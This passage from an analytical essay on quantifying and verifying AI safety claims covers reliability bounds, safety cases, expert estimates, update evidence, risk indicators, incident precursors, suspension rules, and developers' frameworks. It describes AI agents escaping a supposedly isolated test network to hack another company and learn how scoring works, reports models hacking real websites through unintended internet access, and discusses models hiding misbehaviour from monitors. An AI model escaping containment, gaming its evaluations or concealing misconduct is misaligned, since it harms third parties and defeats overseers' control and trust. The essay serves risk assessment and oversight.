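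The model gives single values rather than ranges. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. With three inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of about seven if the errors are unrelated, or 27 if they all point the same way.

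### Expected harm is not the probability of a catastrophe

Most of the $67.9 billion annual total comes from crimes too small to count as the failure event, so a regulator cannot infer from it how likely an AI system is to contribute to a single incident costing more than $1 billion.

The model's inputs allow a rough estimate of that probability. Only two kinds of attack have an average cost above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. AI adds 1.2 infrastructure attempts a year, of which 0.2% succeed, and 0.24 national-scale attempts, of which 0.1% succeed. Together they give about a 0.26% chance of at least one success in a year, more than twice the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a complete target. Attacks through software suppliers would raise the probability further, because some would cost far more than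 their $500 million average.

Anterola and colleagues paid little attention to these two success rates because they barely affect the dollar total. Dividing both rates by ten would change the total by less than $10 million but reduce the probability to 0.026%, well within the limit. A developer that adapts this model to a safety target should therefore concentrate on the rare, expensive attacks. The inputs imply about seven successful attacks of these two kinds a year even without AI, and the developer can check that baseline against incident records.

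Access to the model matters as much as its capability. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights would double the added harm to $135.8 billion, and that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. They cite no evidence for these multipliers. If vetting let through just over three times as much risk as they assume, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. The calculation is more useful for giving auditors a threshold to test. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

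They also propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they would wait until the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. Ten tries can also miss a dangerous model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

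### Where the model runs out of evidence

Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biological weapons because they had so little to check one against. Researchers can use cybercrime records to check estimates of how many attacks occur, how often they succeed or how much they cost. No comparable records exist for sophisticated biological attacks, because almost none have occurred in modern times.

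One analysis divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI currently helps most with finding and using information, while laboratory skill and physical delivery remain harder. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the remaining stages together succeed one time in 1,000. Even if AI made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only from 0.05% to 0.1%. But attackers may have several ways to complete a stage. If two independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a model that includes only one of them understates the risk.

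No existing test both covers the whole chain and can be repeated by outsiders. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

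For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at five times a company's earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. Anthropic's best score on a capabilities index rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the trend, so the model did not cross the threshold. An auditor can check this calculation, but it doesn't estimate the probability of harm.

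### How doubt limits a small probability

A risk model may produce a very small failure probability, but the model may be wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of failing on its next use. This confidence is the assessor's degree of belief, unlike the statistical confidence in the zero-failure rule. It leaves a 1% chance that the claim is wrong, and the assessor has not said how likely failure would be in that case. At worst, it would be certain.

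Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), show how to combine the two numbers. If C is the confidence that the failure probability is at most p, then

P(failure) ≤ Cp + (1 − C) ≈ p + (1 − C)

In the example, this is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1%. The assessor can therefore support a limit of only about one in 100, which is 1,000 times higher than the limit originally claimed.

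| Claimed limit | Confidence in the claim | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5.1% |

The bottom row has the same numbers as the earlier AI target. If an assessor is 95% sure that the system meets its 0.1% yearly limit, the overall chance of failure in a year could still be as high as about 1 in 20. A regulator who wants to keep that chance below 0.1%, including doubt about the evidence, needs more than 99.9% confidence, however small the claimed probability of failure is. The regulator should therefore decide whether the limit covers that doubt before choosing a confidence level.

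Bishop and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic to be practical by itself. A short record without failures lowers it greatly, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. The worst-case failure probability is 1.05% before testing and 0.057% after 50 representative uses without a failure. The most damaging possibility left is then a system that fails about 2% of the time, which would probably have failed already.

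For a yearly AI target, however, one "use" is a whole year. If we are 95% confident that the yearly probability of the failure event is at most 0.1%, its worst-case probability for the next year is 5.1%. That falls to 1.4% after one year without the event and to about 0.3% after ten, assuming that neither the system nor its threats change.

Bishop and colleagues also warn against estimating the risk over many uses by compounding the figure for one use. In the example of 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 100,000, compounding the 1% worst case over 100 uses gives a 63% chance of failure, but the correct worst case is 1.1%. In the worst case, the 1% of doubt is the chance that the system would fail every time, like the backup generator with the wiring defect, so more uses do not increase it.

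### Components that might be perfect

Under these assumptions, no amount of failure-free use can support a limit below the assessor's original p. The assessor has said only that the failure probability is at most p, so in the worst case it is exactly p. To support a stronger claim, the assessor needs some reason to think the system might have no faults at all.

Suppose the assessor who is 99% confident that the probability of failure per use is at most one in 2,000 also thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is faultless. After 10,000 representative uses without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure falls to about one in 300,000. If the assessor gave no weight to the system being faultless, it would never fall below one in 2,000.

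Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge the probability that a program has no faults than to judge a tiny failure rate. An engineer might reasonably say that a simple, carefully checked program could be completely correct. It is harder to justify saying that a complex program certainly has faults but will fail only once in a million uses. A short program that cuts off a language model's network access may be faultless, but the model's training offers little reason to believe that the model itself is.

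Littlewood and Rushby later applied this idea to two safeguards that work together. Engineers can multiply the first safeguard's failure rate by the probability that the second has any fault. Whether the second safeguard has a fault was settled when engineers built it and doesn't depend on the cases it meets. Engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because the same difficult case may make both safeguards fail, as the experiments with multiple software versions showed.

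Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and a simple cut-off has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The chance that both fail on the next dangerous action is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. These numbers may be uncertain, and if both depend on the same team's competence, the assessor cannot just multiply their average estimates, because a bad team would make both worse. The cut-off must also work without relying on the monitor to detect the danger.

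Adding a second safeguard can lower the reliability that must be demonstrated for the first, as it helped to do at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the plant's protection software would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system served as a backup. Regulators accepted the looser figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. An AI developer with weak evidence for one safeguard may likewise do better to add a simple, different one than to commission more analysis of the first.

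### How confidence drains from a safety case

A safety case makes the reasoning behind a claim explicit, so that reviewers can challenge each part. But if the conclusion needs every part to be true, small doubts accumulate. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a case arguing that an AI system lacked the ability to cause serious cyber harm. They found that each part needed 99.3% confidence for overall confidence in the fragment to reach 95%.

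Suppose seven parts of a safety case each have 99.3% confidence. If doubts about the parts are independent, multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%. Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% and does not require independence. A full safety case would have many more parts. With 100 of them, adding the doubts would require 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

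Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in judgements about the future. They suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help, though a flaw in test results shared by all the arguments could still undermine every one of them. They also recommend hiring outsiders to look for flaws.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise current AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model and often showing only that testers found nothing wrong. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash.

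They also found a gap in the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used. The template cites evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough, so a reviewer could accept every test result and still have no reason to accept the conclusion. Their own example covers deception by the AI system and help with weapons of mass destruction, with arguments about development, release and later monitoring for each.

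This criticism is persuasive, but a better record of the design process would not by itself produce a failure probability. Some industries have standards that link development practices to reliability levels, but Barrett and colleagues note that none exists for the most advanced AI. Even IEC 61508, the safety standard with four integrity levels, does not specify how confident an assessor should be that a system has reached its level, according to Bishop and colleagues. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihood and severity with a separate risk model and including the results in the safety case.

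### Whether expert estimates are good enough

Risk models often need numbers that nobody has measured, so analysts ask experts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on expert estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster can normally justify a probability with past cases or a well-tested theory, and neither exists here. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid striking Earth because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but they have no comparable records or theory linking ordinary software accidents to human extinction.

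In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median of 0.38%.

Assessors can't decide whom to believe by looking at forecasters' records on other questions, because success in predicting elections, for example, is not evidence that someone can tell 1% from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

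People who use structured elicitation try to answer this objection by asking narrower questions, so that a reviewer can dispute a particular number instead of an expert's overall feeling about AI. In one common procedure, experts estimate a quantity separately, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. They might estimate how often a ransomware gang with a given AI model would break into a small company, for which past attacks offer some guidance. Touzet and colleagues also recommend checking how well the experts' probabilities match outcomes on other questions, reporting the uncertainty and updating the estimates after incidents.

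The procedure has important limits. Anterola and colleagues report that human experts had worked through only one of the nine cyber scenarios in an earlier study. For biological attacks, they say elicitation can refine estimates but that nobody can check those estimates against attacks that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake.

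Narrow questions can also conceal disagreement. Experts may agree about each step of an attack but disagree about whether early successes would attract more criminals or prompt companies to improve their defences. If the analyst's model leaves out those reactions, combining the experts' answers will make them appear to agree about the total risk when they do not. The analyst should also ask each expert to estimate the total risk, and investigate any large difference from the model's result.

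Whether a system passes can depend on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose nine experts estimate a yearly failure probability of 0.01% and one estimates 5%. The median is 0.01%, which meets a limit of 0.1%, but the average is 0.51%, which exceeds it. The average is the better choice if all ten experts are equally credible, because the median would be the same even if the tenth expert had said 90%. A target should specify the method so that the developer cannot choose it after seeing the answers.

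Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong for extinction and weaker for cybercrime, where data support many parts of a risk model. Biological attacks fall in between. In all three cases, experts can help a developer find the most important uncertainties, but their estimates should count as verification only where evidence could show them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing AI models, when officials can't explain the numbers to the people affected.

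### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A proof could replace some of these judgements. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, with certainty or with a stated probability.

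Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a chemical tank, and the specification requires that the pressure never exceed 50 bar. In the world model, opening the inlet raises the pressure by at most 3 bar a minute, and the pressure never rises while the inlet is closed. Each minute, a simple program reads the pressure and keeps the inlet closed if the reading is above 47 bar. If the pressure starts at 47 bar or below, it can never exceed 50. An engineer can prove this without understanding the AI system, because the program overrides any command to open the inlet after a reading above 47 bar.

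But the proof covers only the tank described by the equations. A real tank might have a faulty gauge, a stuck valve or a chemical reaction that the engineers overlooked. If they are 99% confident that the world model and specification are adequate, the worst-case formula still gives a 1% chance of failure, even though the proof is certain. They can reduce this risk by testing the valve and gauge, and by shutting down the plant whenever the pressure departs from the model's predictions.

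An adequate world model is much harder to write when the system is a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon. The model would have to predict what people do with an answer, what they already know and whether their experiments would work. The specification would also have to distinguish dangerous help from ordinary science teaching. Proving that the chatbot never produces certain words would be much easier, but an attacker could ask for the same information in different words.

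The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the approach, but a guarantee for a general-purpose model still seems far off. Touzet and colleagues wrote in 2025 that provably safe AI still needed research, because developers train today's models instead of specifying how each part should work. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. A verifier that checks only a system's actions avoids some of this difficulty, but it still needs a world model to predict the effects of those actions.

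Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm requirements for the worst events with probability estimates for other risks. An AI developer could do the same with the automatic cut-off described earlier, by proving that an agent's network access ends unless a monitor renews it. The program to be verified would be small and have a clear specification, so it is a good candidate for a component that might be perfect. The developer would still need other evidence that the agent has no second route to the network and that the monitor stops renewing access when it should.

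## Keeping the claim valid as systems and threats change

The evidence behind a safety claim comes from one version of a system, with the tools, users and attackers it had at the time. If any of these changes, the claim can become false even though every figure in the safety case stays the same.

| Change | Effect on the old evidence |
|---|---|
| New model version | Retraining can alter any behaviour, so the measured failure rate belongs to a system that no longer runs |
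| New tools | A bad answer in a chat window becomes a bad action once the model can run commands |
| More users | The failure rate per request may hold, but ten times as many requests bring almost ten times the yearly risk |
| Better attackers | A safeguard that nobody could defeat in March may fail in June, although nobody has touched it |

The developer doesn't control all of these changes. Ziosi and colleagues note that an advanced model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it, so a customer can change the system without telling anyone.

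Strigini (2025) gives an aviation example that shows how much a change to a system can increase risk. Suppose 90% of new, certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger on a new model's first flight faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it because the model might be one of the bad ones. After 500 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about one in 135,000, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then. If the manufacturer then makes a change with a 10% chance of turning a good model into a bad one, the risk on the next flight goes back to about one in 1,000.

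### What to do after an update

A developer can test the new version from scratch, argue that it is no worse than the old one, or reuse the old evidence but give it less weight. Testing from scratch is the easiest to defend but the most expensive. A developer that updates its model every month and wants to show each time that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses would need to run about 36,000 tests a year without a failure.

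Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the past. They consider this too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

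Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much confidence in an old system carries over to its replacement. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. At worst, the 1% and 10% doubts add up to an 11% chance that the assessor has no assurance about the new system, which might then fail on every demand. Tests without failures on the new system reduce this worst case quickly.

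| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

After ten clean tests, the most damaging remaining possibility is that the system fails about a tenth of the time. As with a single system, the worst case never falls below the limit the assessor first accepted, here one in 1,000, unless the assessor allows some chance that there are no faults. If the assessor gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 clean tests of the new one bring the worst case down to about one in 27,000.

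Littlewood and colleagues show that giving a new system's possible failure rates the same starting probabilities as the old system's is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better. An improvement can turn a system that would soon fail testing into one just good enough to pass. In one of their cases, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After the new system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, reusing the old probabilities gives an expected failure rate of about one in 112,000, but it could be as high as about one in 38,000.

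### When old evidence keeps its value

A longer clean record for an old system can even reduce confidence in its replacement. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a new system is no worse than the old one because a better method produced it. The 10% of doubt could lie entirely in the cases where the old system is extremely good, since those are the hardest to match. A very long clean record makes those cases more likely, which increases the doubt. Salako and colleagues found this effect for a self-driving car that moves to a new city. As its clean mileage in the first city grew, the mileage it needed in the second fell at first, then rose without limit.

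Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, give a condition that prevents this. The assessor must be equally confident that the new system is no less safe whatever the old one's true failure rate. After a very long clean record for the old system, the odds that the new one meets a limit p are then at least

φ / (1 − φ) × exp((p − ε)n)

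where φ is the confidence in the improvement, ε is the engineering goal and n is the number of clean tests of the new system. This is the earlier formula for road tests, with φ in place of the confidence θ that the system meets its goal.

Suppose p is one in 1,000, ε is one in 10,000 and θ is 80%. Without the old record, an assessor would need about 1,730 clean tests to reach 95% confidence. With the old record and 90% confidence in the improvement, the assessor would need about 830. With 95% confidence in the improvement, the assessor would need no new tests. But without new tests, the formula supports confidence of no more than φ, however long the old system ran. The reasons for believing in the improvement therefore need as much scrutiny as the record.

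Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for an improvement and reasons to doubt each. The table adapts four of them to AI.

| Change | Why the new system should be no worse | Why it might be | Does the belief hold whatever the old failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds an independent filter | The filter can only block more requests | It may interfere with the existing safeguards | Yes |
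| The developer repairs a known fault in a filter | The failures it caused should stop | Repairs sometimes introduce new faults | Yes |
| The developer trains a new model by a better method | Models trained this way are usually safer | This model may be an exception | No |
| A customer uses the same model for an easier job | Fewer difficult cases should arise | Someone may have misjudged which cases are difficult | No |

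Retraining a language model to remove one bad behaviour changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. An assessor should therefore treat the result as a new model unless the developer can show that the change had no other effects. Many AI releases are updates meant to improve performance, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that such updates need not improve safety.

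Discounting the old evidence is a compromise between keeping all of it and discarding it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through a city's winter and must now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones, a discount of 88%. Further winter evidence adds less and less. The example changes only the driving conditions, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so a developer can't apply the same discount to a new AI model.

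Old records are also more useful if they are detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor whose records count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Even a seemingly cautious use of such records can give a dangerously optimistic result. An AI developer should log each failure's type, the exact software version and the conditions of use, because nobody can reconstruct these after an update.

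### Releasing in stages

A claim is easier to support if it covers only a short period and few users. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole working life, but they may provide enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Six months of safe flight then support a claim about the next six, with a larger fleet. This is the confidence bootstrapping mentioned earlier, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) set out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

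A staged release limits how many people a bad system can harm, but it may not prevent the first disaster. In Strigini's example, a bad airliner model has a 99% chance of crashing at least once in its first 500 flights. If the AI failure event is an attack that kills more than 50 people, one malicious customer in a small trial may be enough to cause it. Staged release therefore works best for faults that cause minor incidents first, and only if the developer watches for those incidents.

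### Turning a tolerance into indicators

A developer can't directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so it needs substitutes that it can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that the developer first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed, and then choose two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a model's score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting how many conversations get past them each month.

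The developer pairs the indicators in a rule that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must meet a certain standard. A risk model links the score, the standard and the tolerance, so any two determine the third. If the developer can't meet the required standard, it must pause development until it can.

In a fictional example from the framework, once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the developer must protect it at security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. Security levels describe only how hard a model is to steal, so a complete rule also needs a safeguard standard against misuse by criminals who use the official service.

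Suppose the risk model gives a 4% chance a year that someone steals the model despite level 3 security, and a 5% chance that a capable criminal group gets sustained help from it through the official service. In either case, the attackers have a 10% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The total risk is 0.4% + 0.5%, or 0.9%, which is within the tolerance. Now suppose a model with a 60% score really gives attackers a 30% chance of causing that damage.

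| | As modelled | If the link is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 60% | 60% |
| Security level | 3 | 3 |
| Attackers' chance of success | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly risk | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Both indicators look the same in both columns, so the developer would pass every check while running nearly three times the permitted risk. Waiting for a disaster would probably not reveal the mistake either, because there is a 92% chance of three years without one.

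The link can also weaken over time. A developer might train a model on problems similar to those in the test, which raises its score more than its real ability. Someone might also connect the model to better hacking tools, making it more capable than its recorded score indicates. Campos and colleagues recommend repeating the tests both at fixed intervals and as training uses more computing power, with at least as much effort as attackers would use. They also suggest watching for changes outside the company, such as more criminals using AI, and setting thresholds for real incidents after release.

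*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concedes that present methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard standard keeps risk within the tolerance. It gave one developer's framework only 25% on this point. That framework paired capability levels with safeguards but had not shown beforehand that the safeguards would be sufficient.

A developer can allow for an uncertain estimate by leaving a margin. If the attackers' chance of success might be three times the estimate, the calculated risk should be no more than a third of the tolerance, or 0.33% in this example. The developer should also check the parts of the risk model that events can contradict. If the estimated chance of a criminal group getting sustained help is 5% a year, two such cases in one year should happen only about once in 800 years. If two occur, the estimate is probably wrong, even if neither group caused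 much damage.

### Learning from near misses

Events that come close to a failure are called precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed them systematically since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When something goes wrong at a nuclear power station, analysts enter the event into the plant's risk model as having happened. They keep the usual failure probabilities for the safety systems that worked, since those systems could have failed, and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was given the event.

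The earlier cooling-pipe example shows the calculation. The pipe breaks once every 100 years, and the backup cooling then fails 1% of the time. If the pipe breaks and the backup works, nobody is harmed, but the conditional probability of core damage given the break was still 1%. Analysts can treat a hidden defect similarly. Suppose inspectors find that the backup has been inoperable for the past three months. The chance of a pipe break in that time was 0.25%, and any break would have damaged the core, so the defect added about 0.25 percentage points to the risk of core damage.

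The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as significant if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's analysts estimated the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

Precursors can also test the risk model. If the model predicts that a certain pipe will break once a century at each of 100 plants, about one should break each year. Three breaks a year for several years would show that the model's estimate is too low, long before any core was damaged.

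An AI developer could apply the same method when someone gets past a filter or an agent leaves its permitted network. Estimating what would have happened next is the hard part. Nuclear engineers test backup pumps and know roughly how often they fail, but an AI developer may have little evidence about how often its remaining safeguards fail. The analyst must also use each remaining safeguard's failure rate against attackers skilled enough to defeat the first safeguard, which is likely to be higher than its average rate.

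### When a test causes the harm

As Campos and colleagues point out, an AI system can be dangerous while still in development, so a precursor can occur before release. Suppose a developer tests 1,200 copies of an AI agent for hacking ability on a network it believes is isolated. But the network has a way out, and 700 of the agents use it to break into another company's computers to find out how the test awards points. The developer takes a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

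This imaginary incident would contradict several assumptions that a drafter might make without writing them down.

| Assumption | How the imaginary incident contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Tests create evidence but no risk | The test itself leads to a break-in at another company |
| Exposure begins when the developer releases a model | The developer has not released the agents |
| Copies of a model fail independently | Hundreds of agents take part in the same attack |
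| The developer will quickly notice a failure | The developer needs a week to trace the attack to its own agents |

The assumption that copies fail independently affects the arithmetic most. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of joining an attack, we would expect one or two to join, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so. A failure rate per agent is not very useful when agents can influence one another. The developer should estimate the rate for whole groups of agents working at the same time, although this gives far fewer independent tests because each group counts as only one.

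Such an incident would also raise doubts about the test results. If agents study how an evaluation is scored, they may get high scores by learning to satisfy the scorer, and a clean record may mean only that the scorer missed something. An assessor should therefore re-examine earlier results from the same test environment before using them as risk indicators.

A break-in like this would be a precursor of the failure event in the earlier AI target, an incident that costs more than $1 billion or harms more than 50 people. If a developer had four such break-ins a year, it could stay within a yearly limit of 0.1% only if each had less than a one-in-4,000 chance of leading to that event. To support a claim that the chance is that low, the developer would need to know which other systems the agents could have reached, what they could have done there and how soon someone would have stopped them.

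### Rules for suspending a claim

A developer that waits for an incident before deciding what should invalidate its claim will have to choose while a release is at stake. The target should therefore contain the rules from the start:

> The claim expires six months after the independent assessor accepts it, or when the system has handled the number of requests forecast for that period, whichever comes first. A retrained model, or one with new tools or wider permissions, needs a new claim before anyone uses it outside a contained test. Three events suspend the claim immediately: the discovery of a method that defeats a listed safeguard, evidence that a test environment was not isolated, and any incident estimated to have more than a 0.1% chance of leading to the failure event. During a suspension, the developer must stop new releases, further training of the affected model, and any test or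 use that gives it access to outside systems. Only the assessor can end the suspension, after publishing the reasons.

The numbers are placeholders, but the expiry date should depend on use as well as time, because a sudden rise in traffic can produce six months of expected exposure in one month. The 0.1% trigger equals the entire yearly limit in the earlier target. One incident that meets the trigger would not prove that the developer has exceeded the limit, since an event with a 1% chance of ending in disaster could happen once every ten years and add only 0.1% a year to the risk. It would justify stopping to find out whether the event is that rare.

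Campos and colleagues recommend that a named senior manager own each risk and that a separate chief risk officer challenge the owner's decisions. This is sensible for routine choices, but both people work for a company that loses money during a suspension. The rules should therefore let either of them start a suspension but not end it. The assessor also needs direct access to incident records. Without it, the developer could avoid a suspension by giving every incident a low estimate.

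The list of activities to stop has to include testing and training as well as releases, because a break-in can happen during a test, but it need not include everything. If an update caused the problem, the developer can return customers to the previous version, provided that version's safety claim has not expired and it is still safe against current attackers. If attackers have found a new method that works on both versions, the developer has to restrict access until it has a working safeguard.

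## How current AI safety commitments measure up

Four leading AI developers have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough, but none has set a complete safety target. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European law, and OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in setting numerical limits.

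| Document | Failure event | Probability | Horizon | Threats | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Global catastrophe; for new weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Attackers must not become "significantly more likely" to succeed | None | Misuse, theft, sabotage by AI, automated research | A "strong argument" |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Estimated for three of four kinds of risk, but with no stated limit | None | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | A "holistic judgment" with safety margins |
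| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe" harm | None | None | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, misalignment, automated research | A safety case that the company reviews |
| xAI's 2025 framework | A forbidden answer or a lie in a test | Below 1 in 20 for forbidden answers and 1 in 2 for lies | None | Whatever the test questions cover | None |

All four developers list threats, but none gives a time horizon. Only xAI sets a numerical limit on failures, and that limit applies to bad answers in a test rather than to real-world harm.

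### What "low" risk means at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about each threat. For sabotage, that means a strong argument that its AI systems will not cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A rise in odds is a poor failure event because nobody can observe it. A target would need an event that investigators can recognise, such as a model secretly altering the results of safety research.

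These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them regardless of what its competitors do. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their main conclusions are words such as "low" and "very low".

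The policy attaches no probability to these labels, so a reader can see that a rating has changed but not by how much. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". If the correction had been from, say, 0.5% to 0.05%, readers could have judged how much the mistake mattered.

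In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, explains that Anthropic's separate claims implied that the main part of the risk was very low, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Its best estimate of the probability may not have changed. A single label cannot show whether the probability rose or the confidence fell, so a target needs separate numbers for probability and confidence.

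Thezvi also points out that Anthropic could not have rated the overall risk "very low". Anthropic rated one part of that risk, misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

The August report treats each remaining part as a product of three factors: the probability of the misalignment, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. This structure is sensible, but the report states the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. For severe misalignment that is widespread and still unknown, Anthropic claims that it is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose such misalignment would certainly cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it.

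| Meaning of "very unlikely" | Meaning of "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 60% | 4% |

Both readings fit ordinary English, and the second gives a risk 200 times higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by defining its terms. It uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, which is 100 times the yearly limit in the earlier AI target.

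Many of the claims also depend on the assumption that the models are bad at hiding what they do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this is false, and a 10% chance of catastrophe within a year if it is. That alone adds 0.5% to the year's risk, five times the earlier limit. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice hidden misbehaviour, because it had already missed misbehaviour that wasn't hidden. During one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

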